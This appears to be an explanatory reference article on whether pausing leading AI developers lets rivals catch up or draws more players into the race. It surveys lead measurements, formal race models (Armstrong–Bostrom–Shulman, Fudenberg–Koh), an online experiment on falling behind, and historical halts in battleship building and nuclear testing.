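# Does Halting the Leading AI Developers Let Rivals Catch Up and Add Players to the Race?

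## What the question asks and how leads are measured

A few companies, most of them American, train the world's most capable AI models. Since 2023 researchers, campaigners and, more recently, some of the companies' chief executives have proposed that these companies slow down or stop for a time so that safety work can keep up with the models' capabilities. The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached at a given time. The leader is the developer at the frontier, and a follower is a developer that is behind but still competing. A pause is a temporary stop to a particular activity, and its effects depend largely on which activity stops.

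The standard objection to a pause, in its strongest form, is that the leaders are only months ahead, so a halt long enough to be useful would let rivals catch up and some pass them. More developers would then be near the frontier, each with a rival close behind and little room for caution. Those in front would be the ones that refused to stop, who are probably less careful, and the leaders would be in a hurry when they resumed. The world would get dangerous AI at about the same date as without a pause, but from developers taking less care.

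In *How to think about slowing AI*, a contributor to a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum makes most of this case against a US moratorium. The contributor argues that after a moratorium ended, progress would be faster for a while, more laboratories would share the lead, many of them abroad, and the leading ones would be less safe. Politicians make the argument more briefly. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a US Treasury official says: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Even Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accepts part of the argument, though he wants the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

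The objection bundles together four claims, and any of them can be true while another is false:

1. Followers catch up: they reach the last model the leader made before it stopped.
2. Followers overtake: they go beyond that model.
3. The number of active developers near the frontier rises because of the pause.
4. Total risk rises, meaning the probability of a catastrophe from AI, whoever builds it.

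A follower might catch up with the leader's last model by copying, then slow down without overtaking it because it had nothing left to copy. The number of developers might grow during a pause for other reasons, so it has to be compared with the number expected over the same months without a pause. Total risk might fall even though rivals caught up, if the leader used the time well.

Not everyone agrees that followers catch up. A commenter on *How to think about slowing AI* doubts that anyone else would have scaled up language models for years if OpenAI had not done it, since a field can fall out of fashion and nobody learns to run giant computing clusters without building them. That is a fair point about a time when only one company was scaling up language models, but it is weaker in 2026, when several companies are spending on this and are a few months apart.

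### What stops, and who stops it

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that participants in a debate on pausing could not agree on what "pause" meant, and the word still covers quite different acts. A developer can stop training new models, stop using a finished model internally (above all to build the next one), or stop releasing models to customers while continuing everything else.

Anthropic did some of each in 2026. It delayed the start of pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a very large dataset) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research aimed at making later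 models more capable. It had earlier held back a model called Mythos from February to June, which Amodei later said probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

The calendar length of a pause is a poor guide to how much it delays progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, ran these measures through a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The six-week pretraining delay set dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days. The 14-day wait, though shorter, delayed the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over that research.

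Lifland thinks the figure for pretraining is a little too low, and these figures all come from one group's model. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he also concedes in his notes that continuing research will make up some of the delay, though by no means all. Outsiders can't settle the matter because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date.

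A developer can also slow down without stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that "pacing" does not mean halting training. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, defines it as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping its computing power, while continuing to deploy AI.

Proposals also differ in whether one company, one country, or all the leaders together would stop. *How to think about slowing AI* argues that a careful laboratory that slows alone makes itself irrelevant. It says a joint slowdown by all the leading laboratories would be excellent once AI is close to dangerous, but a mistake before then, because they would use up their lead over everyone else too early. The widest proposals cover everyone. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes one that would end worldwide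 production of chips suited to training, while approved models kept running.

### Two gaps, and why release dates blur them

Suppose the leader's best model scored 110 on a capability index in April, and its best model in July scores 130. A follower reaches 110 in July, three months after the leader did, so the backward-looking gap is three months. But the follower gains only four points a month, so it needs another five months to reach 130. This catch-up time is the forward-looking gap. By the time the follower reaches 130 in December, the leader will have improved further unless it has paused.

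*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) makes this distinction and notes that people usually quote the backward-looking figure because the other, the catch-up time, is a forecast. The forecast matters more for a pause, because the leader stops advancing and the catch-up time is how long it has before a rival matches it.

Measuring by release dates gets both gaps wrong, mainly because developers use models before they sell them. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company launched it on 7 April. In the earlier example, the leader might have had its 110 model in house by February and an unreleased model at 140 by July. If the follower releases its own models at once, the lead is then five months rather than three, and the catch-up time is seven and a half months rather than five. A leader that only holds back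 its releases will therefore appear to lose some of its lead even though it has not. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the measured American lead to account for this use before release.

Releases also come in steps, so a follower looks closest just before the leader's next launch. An analyst can place the follower between the nearest models above and below it, or fit trend lines, which smooth out the steps but can hide a real change of pace. The measured gap also depends on the test. On one index, scaling01 put the Chinese model Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind, and on another about five months. The starting date matters too. The central forecast from scaling01 was that Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, would match Mythos Preview nearly nine months after the Mythos launch in April, which is a little over five months after Kimi K3 was announced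 in July.

### Counting the players

The number of developers "at the frontier" depends on how far a developer can trail the leader and still count. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in late 2026 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. At least four companies are within a limit just under 18 points. A limit of 18 points adds Moonshot, and a slightly wider one adds its Chinese competitors.

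How a pause changes the number of players depends on who pauses. In this example, five invented developers, A to E, are 0, 2, 4, 7 and 10 months behind the frontier, and those that do not pause continue at full speed. A developer that pauses still counts as a player.

| Distance from the frontier | Before | After A alone stops for six months | After A, B and C stop together for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
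| Within 3 months | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Within 6 months | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Within 12 months | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If A stops alone, B passes it and advances the frontier, and the number of developers at the frontier stays the same. If A, B and C all stop, the frontier stays where it is and the other developers catch up to it. No new organisation has started training models in either case. Showing that a pause draws in new entrants would require evidence that a developer started, or found the money to continue, because the leader had stopped.

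### What a pause costs the leader

A rough accounting rule helps to keep the cases comparable. It is this reference's own and comes from no source. If a leader that is L months ahead stops for P months, and the follower keeps a share k of its normal speed, the remaining lead is

L − kP

Many estimates put the American lead over China at roughly seven months, so L = 7. A pause of half a month would leave a lead of 6.5 months at k = 1 and 6.75 at k = 0.5, so the value of k hardly matters. It matters a great deal for a six-month pause, which would leave one month at k = 1 and four at k = 0.5. The follower draws level when the pause reaches L/k, which is seven months at k = 1 and fourteen at k = 0.5. A longer pause gives a negative result, which means that the follower has overtaken the leader.

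P must measure lost progress, not calendar time. Anthropic's six weeks would give a P of 1.5 months at face value and about 0.1 months on Lifland's model. If the leader slows to a fraction m of its usual speed, the remaining lead is L − (k − m)P, so running at half speed for six months against a follower at full speed (k = 1) shortens the lead by three months.

The rule also assumes a steady lead, meaning that the follower normally moves as fast as the leader. If the leader was pulling away, as in the example with the index, the rule overstates the loss. At k = 1, it predicts that the follower will catch up after three months, when doing so actually takes five. The lead might even grow so fast that the follower can no longer catch up. RAND models competing blocs in which capability, deployment and reinvestment reinforce one another, and finds that the rivals converge under some conditions,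 while under others the gap becomes effectively permanent.

The hardest term to estimate is k. Followers owe part of their speed to the leader, through copied outputs, published ideas, cheaper data and theft. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream, and estimates that Chinese developers, who are six or seven months behind, would be thirteen or fourteen months behind without it. Sometimes followers benefit just from learning that an approach works. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, conclude from cases like this that a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. They allow for exceptions, such as advanced chip lithography and stealth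 aircraft, where the know-how is held in factories and leads have lasted for decades.

If that's right, k should fall during a long pause, though probably not at the start, because the follower can still learn from the leader's existing models until it has nearly caught up. Suppose k is 1 until the follower catches up and 0.5 afterwards. With L = 7 and a twelve-month pause, the follower catches up after seven months and ends 2.5 months ahead, compared with five months ahead if k had stayed at 1. But k could also rise above 1 if researchers and money leave the paused developer for its rivals. *AI pause will likely backfire* raises a version of this worry, that a pause would push research into countries with looser rules.

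### Five routes to more or less risk

This arithmetic doesn't measure a halt's effect on total risk. A halt can change that risk in five ways: it can allow time for safety work, shrink the lead, add players, let a less careful developer win, and make development rebound faster afterward.

The point of pausing is to gain time for safety work, and the value of that time depends on the models researchers have to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that worries people now. He thinks an extra year or two today could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The disagreement matters here because L/k is the most time a leader can gain by acting alone, and no plausible k turns a seven-month lead into many years.

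If their lead is smaller, the leading developers can stop for less time later, when the models are more dangerous, before rivals catch up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model the link between lead and caution mathematically. With more players, more organisations could make a fatal mistake, and any agreement would have to include more parties.

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes the careful company's AI and how likely it is to lose that company the lead, and people who argue about pausing often disagree about both. Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, imagines that things go well 80% of the time if a careful company builds powerful AI quickly, and 60% if one of its rivals does. On those odds, a halt that simply hands the win to a rival doubles the risk of a bad outcome, from 20% to 40%. But if a pause would halve the careful company's own risk,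 to 10%, it is worth taking as long as the chance of losing first place because of it is below one in three.

A rebound after a pause can do harm even if nobody catches up. If training stops while chips continue to accumulate, developers can use the idle compute as soon as the pause ends. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that capabilities could then increase almost overnight, and that the jump would be larger after a longer pause. This concern applies to long training halts that don't limit chip production, and hardly applies to a six-week pause.

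A halt might also change what rivals choose to do. The commenter on *How to think about slowing AI* argues that a company or country that gives up an advantage shows that it is sincere about the danger, and Lifland wants an early American pause partly to signal seriousness to China. If that worked, rivals would slow down too, and k would drop for political reasons. As a precedent, the commenter cites the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose decision to speak publicly about the risks the commenter credits with a large effect on researchers and governments, though neither was giving up a lead to a competitor.

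## The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman race model and an experiment on falling behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) put the argument that a smaller lead makes developers less careful into mathematical form ten years before the best-known call for a pause. It models a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The paper began as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a version appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016. Nobody pauses in the model, but it shows why a close rival would lead a developer to cut corners and which assumptions the argument depends on.

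### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. It then picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk, because the other teams never build anything.

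A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The range of team capabilities, μ, sets how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, even the weakest team can beat a fully careful leader by dropping its precautions, but if they range from 0 to 4, it usually can't.

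Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

### What the teams know about each other

If teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, they all choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its success is now less likely by ε. The gain from the cut is therefore εes/μ and the cost is ε/n. They balance at

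s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, its safety level is

s = x/(en − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble and strong teams are careful. The strongest team still wins, so the danger comes from races in which even the strongest team is weak.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, only the two best matter. With Δ for the capability gap between them, the leader's safety level is

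s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. The paper's formulas for the overall probability of disaster give these values when e = 0.5:

| What teams know | μ = 0.5, two teams | μ = 0.5, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Only their own capability | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Whether it's worse for teams to know everyone's capability or just their own depends on how much capability matters relative to safety (μ) and on the enmity between teams (e). More teams usually mean more risk. The exception is when capability matters a lot and teams know only their own, because extra teams then make it less likely that the winner is a weak team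 taking risks.

AI developers today are closest to knowing everyone's capability. They can test each other's released models, although they can't see the unreleased ones.

### Why a smaller gap means less safety

The formula s = Δ/e comes from the choice facing the follower, here the second-best team. It starts Δ behind, so it can only win by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by more than Δ. The most it can get from winning is therefore just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

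s − Δ = (1 − e)s

which gives s = Δ/e, as in the paper. If the leader were any more careful than this, the follower would take more risk and win. If it were any less careful, it would add to its own risk for no benefit.

Strictly, this is the safest of several equilibria when e is below 1. A follower willing to take more risk than is in its own interest could force the leader's safety level down as far as Δ. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

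If e = 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, its safety level is 0.6 and the probability of disaster is 0.4. If a pause shrinks the gap to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster doubles to 0.8. The leader does not need to go below 0.2, because the follower would gain nothing by winning. To win, the follower would have to choose a safety level just under 0.1, which is worth just under 0.1 to it, while letting the leader win is worth half of 0.2, or 0.1.

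Losing some of a lead doesn't always have this effect. With e = 0.5, any leader more than 0.5 ahead takes full precautions, so its lead can shrink from 0.9 to 0.6 without adding any risk. If the two teams are level, they take no precautions and disaster is certain. If the pause continues and the follower overtakes, the risk falls as the new leader pulls ahead, and is back to 0.4 when its lead reaches 0.3.

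That last result shows that the model leaves out a large part of the case against pausing, the worry that a less careful developer would win. Its teams differ in capability but are otherwise alike, so a rival that gets ahead is exactly as careful as the old leader would have been with the same lead.

It does have something to say about the number of players. On average, the capabilities of n teams divide the range from 0 to μ into n + 1 equal intervals. The best team is therefore at nμ/(n + 1) on average and the second-best at (n − 1)μ/(n + 1), so the expected gap between them is

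μ/(n + 1)

Going from two teams to five halves the leader's average lead, from μ/3 to μ/6. When μ is at most e, no leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions, and the average probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). With μ and e both at 0.5, this gives the table's values of 0.67 for two teams and 0.83 for five.

When capabilities are public, extra teams add danger only because they tend to narrow the gap between the leader and the second-place team. If a halt brings the third and fourth developers nearer to the front but leaves that gap unchanged, the risk in the model stays the same. A halt also can't add teams in the model, because the number of teams, n, is fixed before the race starts.

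### Adding the benefits of a pause

The teams choose once and the race is over. The model doesn't include time, so it has no catch-up time, and the L − kP rule for the lead that remains after a pause can't be applied. It also has only one prize and one way for things to go wrong, so a developer that comes second can't sell a slightly worse AI or cause a disaster of its own. Most importantly, nobody learns anything about safety during a pause, so the model can show the harm from a smaller lead but not what the leader gains by pausing.

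One more number is enough to include that benefit. Suppose that safety work during the pause removes a share q of whatever disaster risk the leader's precautions would have left, and that the follower doesn't get the results. With e = 0.5 and the gap down to 0.1, the same reasoning about the follower's choice gives the leader a probability of success of

(0.1 + 0.9q)/(0.5 + 0.5q)

If q is zero, this is 0.2, as before. If q is one third, it is 0.6, the same as before the pause, when the leader was 0.3 ahead. So in this example, a pause that gives up two thirds of the lead still lowers the risk if it removes more than a third of the leader's remaining risk. One reason a reduction of this size is enough is that losing to a safer leader is less bad for the follower, so the follower has less reason to take risks to avoid losing.

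If the follower gets the same safety results, the pause has to remove more of the remaining risk, over five ninths, because the follower has a decent chance of success even with no precautions and is more tempted to race. The model leaves out the harm that followers' own systems can do, so this result isn't a reason for real developers to keep safety research secret. But the model shows that a pause can reduce risk overall even under assumptions that make a shrinking lead very dangerous.

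### Races with luck in them

A score that is higher by a hair always wins in the 2013 model, which is why level teams abandon all their precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up but add luck. They model two states, each with a performance k equal to its capability minus its safety level. State 1 wins with probability

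exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If state 1 is ahead by 0.1, it wins about 55% of the time when m = 2 and more than 99% of the time when m = 50. The 2013 rule is the limit in which m is infinitely large. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one, and low when nobody is sure which approach will work.

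They find that more decisive races are more dangerous over most of the range they study, and that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when a race is highly decisive. Public knowledge can show two states that they are far apart, so they compete less, or that they are close, so they drop their precautions to win. The first effect is larger in less decisive races. A shrinking lead should therefore do less damage where luck plays a big part, because being slightly ahead matters less. It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Much of the progress comes from scaling up and refining known methods, which suggests the race is highly decisive, but a single new idea could still change who leads.

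Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect on safety grows relative to the winner's. Safety is then a public good, so each state has less reason to contribute to it.

Closer rivals are not always more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state deploys the risky technology only if it catches up. A halt that lets it catch up would then remove a reason for restraint. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of this work as finding that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. Between bitter enemies, a halt that narrowed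 the gap could therefore make things safer.

### Models in which developers can stop

Newer models let the players stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives governments a choice between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research or how prepared institutions are, rises at a constant speed g, slower than a racing firm. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk never falls as that firm gets further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

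The firms care only about profit. Extra capability raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β, where α is larger than β. What happens depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the average rate of disaster the firms would face if they raced from the threshold:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are stable.
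- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and racing is not.

If both firms race, each one's growth partly cancels the other's, so the extra growth is worth only α − β. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up the full α. So there is a middle range in which both firms would be better off holding back, but neither wants to do so alone.

One of the paper's examples is in this middle range, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader has a capability of 0.20, equal to the safety threshold, and the follower has 0.10. The leader slows to the speed at which safety improves, and the follower races until it catches up. If both then keep to the threshold, neither runs any further risk. But if the follower keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The difference is only about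 1.5%, but it's enough to stop a profit-maximising leader from slowing down.

In the cooperative version, the leader lets its rival catch up because it expects both firms to hold back once they are level. The usual objection to a pause assumes that the follower would keep going, which is one of the model's two stable outcomes. Above the upper limit, the leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never stops.

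This doesn't help when the leader is already far above the safety threshold. Such a leader keeps racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. Hidden models also make restraint harder, since a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the paper's version with hidden models, firms can sustain restraint in the middle range only if they reveal new models soon enough after building them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to shorten this delay.

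The model has only two firms and no way for others to join, so we can't use it to test whether a pause adds players. Safety in the model also improves at the same speed whatever the firms do. Since nobody has measured the effective hazard of AI development, we can't tell from the model which of the three ranges we are in.

*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never start again. It finds that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the frontier goes no further than the point where a firm would stop if it thought its rival's capability was fixed. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. The argument extends to more than two firms, so adding players doesn't in itself remove this limit.

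If firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can also be stable. Faster detection eventually solves this problem, but it can make things worse first. When a firm isn't sure that its rival is rational, quick detection means it loses little by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, so each firm may end up waiting for the other.

The apparent contradiction between these papers and the 2013 finding that information is dangerous comes from the different kinds of information they consider. Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are but cannot respond to their rivals' actions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see whether their rivals slow down and can react. So for a pause, it may be more useful for rivals to know that a leader has really stopped than to know exactly how far ahead it is.

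### Do people who fall behind take more risks?

All these results are about calculating players. To see what people do, Fernández Domingos and Han (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine rounds.

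The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Players also earned a few points in each round, and Unsafe always earned more than Safe: 2.4 points instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other player chose Unsafe. But winners who had chosen Unsafe, unlike losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

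Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two predictions: that players would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, even though at 90% two players who always chose Unsafe could expect only 6.8 points each, compared with 59 each for two who always chose Safe.

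The 10% group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This was about a third of a standard deviation more than each of the other groups, a difference that is barely significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers added this group after seeing the earlier results, and about 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In the regressions that control for nationality and earlier moves, the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

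The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis and is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.34, which would raise a 50% chance to about 57%. The result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate changes sign, and the player ahead was more likely to choose Unsafe again.

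There is better evidence that players responded to each other. In the fullest version of the main analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the other player had just chosen Unsafe. This figure also shrinks, to about 1.3, and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057) in the analysis that the researchers registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these links as cause and effect, because each move depends on the whole history of the race.

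A pause by the leader wouldn't necessarily add risk, even if falling behind did make people reckless. The pause would let the follower draw level, which should make the follower more careful and the leader less so. The analysis assumes that each step gained or lost changes behavior by the same amount, so the two changes would roughly cancel out. They don't cancel out in the 2013 model, where risk depends only on the leader's precautions. The players' response to a rival's last move is more relevant to a pause, since it suggests that visible caution by one developer might make another more cautious. But players could only choose the slower option, not stop.

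### Four strategies, and what volunteers can tell us about companies

To explain these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four types of player. One always chooses Safe and one always chooses Unsafe. The other two copy their opponent's previous move, with one starting on Safe and the other on Unsafe. In a simulated population, players tend to imitate those who earn more and occasionally switch types at random. When players mostly imitate success, always choosing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%, copying after an Unsafe start does best at 60%, and copying after a Safe start does best at 90%.

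Always choosing Safe is never stable, because an opponent can play Unsafe once and Safe from then on, and win by half a step at almost no risk. For AI developers, this would mean that rivals could exploit a promise to be careful whatever they do, while a promise to match their behaviour might hold. But the copying strategy's success at 90% is partly a product of the rules, because the setback only hits winners, whereas coming second would be no protection in a real catastrophe. Against an Unsafe opponent, a player who starts Safe and then copies stays half a step behind to the end, and so never faces the setback.

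The model fits the volunteers' behaviour best when imitation is weak and random switching is common. It can roughly reproduce how often people chose Unsafe, but that doesn't show they were following any of these strategies.

The volunteers are a poor substitute for AI companies. They spent about 20 minutes on the study, competed for a £2 prize, and couldn't talk to each other or make an agreement. There are more than two AI companies, and they have boards, lawyers, regulators and reputations to consider. They also have far more at stake and far more time to think, which could make them either more careful than the volunteers or more determined to win.

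A more basic limitation is that the experiment had no comparison group without competition. Every player had a rival and the same incentive to beat that rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition and how much to the higher payoff per round. Testing the effect of a halt would require a version in which one player starts ahead and can stop for a few rounds to make later moves safer, and in which both players lose their earnings if a disaster occurs.

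## Halts in naval building, nuclear testing and biological weapons

Governments have stopped arms programmes when the stakes were high and rivals were close behind them. Five naval powers agreed to pause battleship building in 1922, and the three nuclear powers jointly paused testing in 1958. The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969, and the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

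### Battleships, 1922–1936

After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, and the United States had the money to build a larger one. President Woodrow Wilson's 1919 proposal would have added more than 50 major warships and made the American fleet larger than the British, according to the U.S. Navy. But voters rejected Wilson's agenda in 1920, and his successor, Warren Harding, invited the other naval powers to a conference in Washington. So the country that could have taken the lead proposed the halt in naval building, though Congress might never have paid for the extra ships.

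The five signatories of the 1922 treaty promised to "abandon their respective capital ship building programmes" (official British text, FCDO, 1924). Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers, the most powerful warships of the time. With a few exceptions, the signatories could not start new ones for ten years. The treaty limited the fleets to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, according to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2018). Britain could build two new battleships immediately because it had none under construction and its fleet was falling behind in quality. In 1930 the powers extended the break to the end of 1936, although France and Italy kept the right to build some ships they were already entitled to (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, NavWeaps).

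Japan accepted a limit of 60% of the American tonnage. When the talks began, its fleet of capital ships was 55% the size of America's but its GDP was only 18% of America's, according to an encyclopedia article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, so an open race would probably have left it much further behind. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the head of Japan's delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limits would also shrink the fleet that threatened Japan. His chief naval aide also recognized that American industry could build almost without limit, but concluded that Japan had to arm as thoroughly as possible for a war he considered inevitable.

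While the break in building lasted, Japan couldn't catch up with the United States in battleships, but the United States gave up the chance to extend its lead.

Competition moved to the ships that the ceilings didn't cover. The treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes. It did limit each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and the big navies were soon building cruisers up to that size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on a ceiling for cruisers, and the United States, Britain and Japan accepted one only in 1930. Aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons didn't count towards the limits either, so Japan designed one to stay under that weight.

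Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and on 15 January 1936 its delegates walked out of another conference in London. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, leaders in Washington and London reacted calmly and were confident of winning any new race. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. It was larger than any other navy's ships, but American shipyards went on to outbuild Japan by a wide margin.

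Germany came closest to being a new player. It had not signed the Washington treaty, and in 1929 it started building a small, heavily armed battleship. But Germany had built battleships before the war, and the limits that shaped this one came from the peace treaty of 1919. The break in building did make such a ship more useful, since rivals had few new ships both fast enough to catch it and strong enough to sink it. Still, there is little reason to think Germany would have stayed out of the race if the others had kept building.

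### Nuclear tests, 1958–1961

By 1958 the United States had carried out more than twice as many nuclear tests as the Soviet Union. In March the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing if the West did too, as a senator recalled in a 1963 debate, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States made its own offer to stop in August, when its current test series was nearing its end. By early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped.

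The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had each just finished a series of nuclear tests, so the halt held them back little at first. But they had no signed agreement and no inspectors. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that the three countries were still negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva when John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961.

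France became the fourth nuclear power during the moratorium, when it exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960. The halt didn't cause this, because the French programme was already several years old in April 1958, when the government ordered preparations for a test in early 1960, and the other powers had not yet stopped testing. The halt also didn't stop France from going ahead. Soviet negotiators complained in 1961 that an American ally was still testing, so testing by a newcomer outside the agreement became one of the arguments for ending it.

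The Soviet Union announced in August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and began on 1 September. It carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest man-made explosion ever, at 58 megatons according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In the *White House Statement on Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Kennedy blamed the Soviet Union's "unilateral decision". Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that Western threats of war over Germany had forced him to resume testing, according to *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, a post on Realtime1960s, a blog that retells the news of the period.

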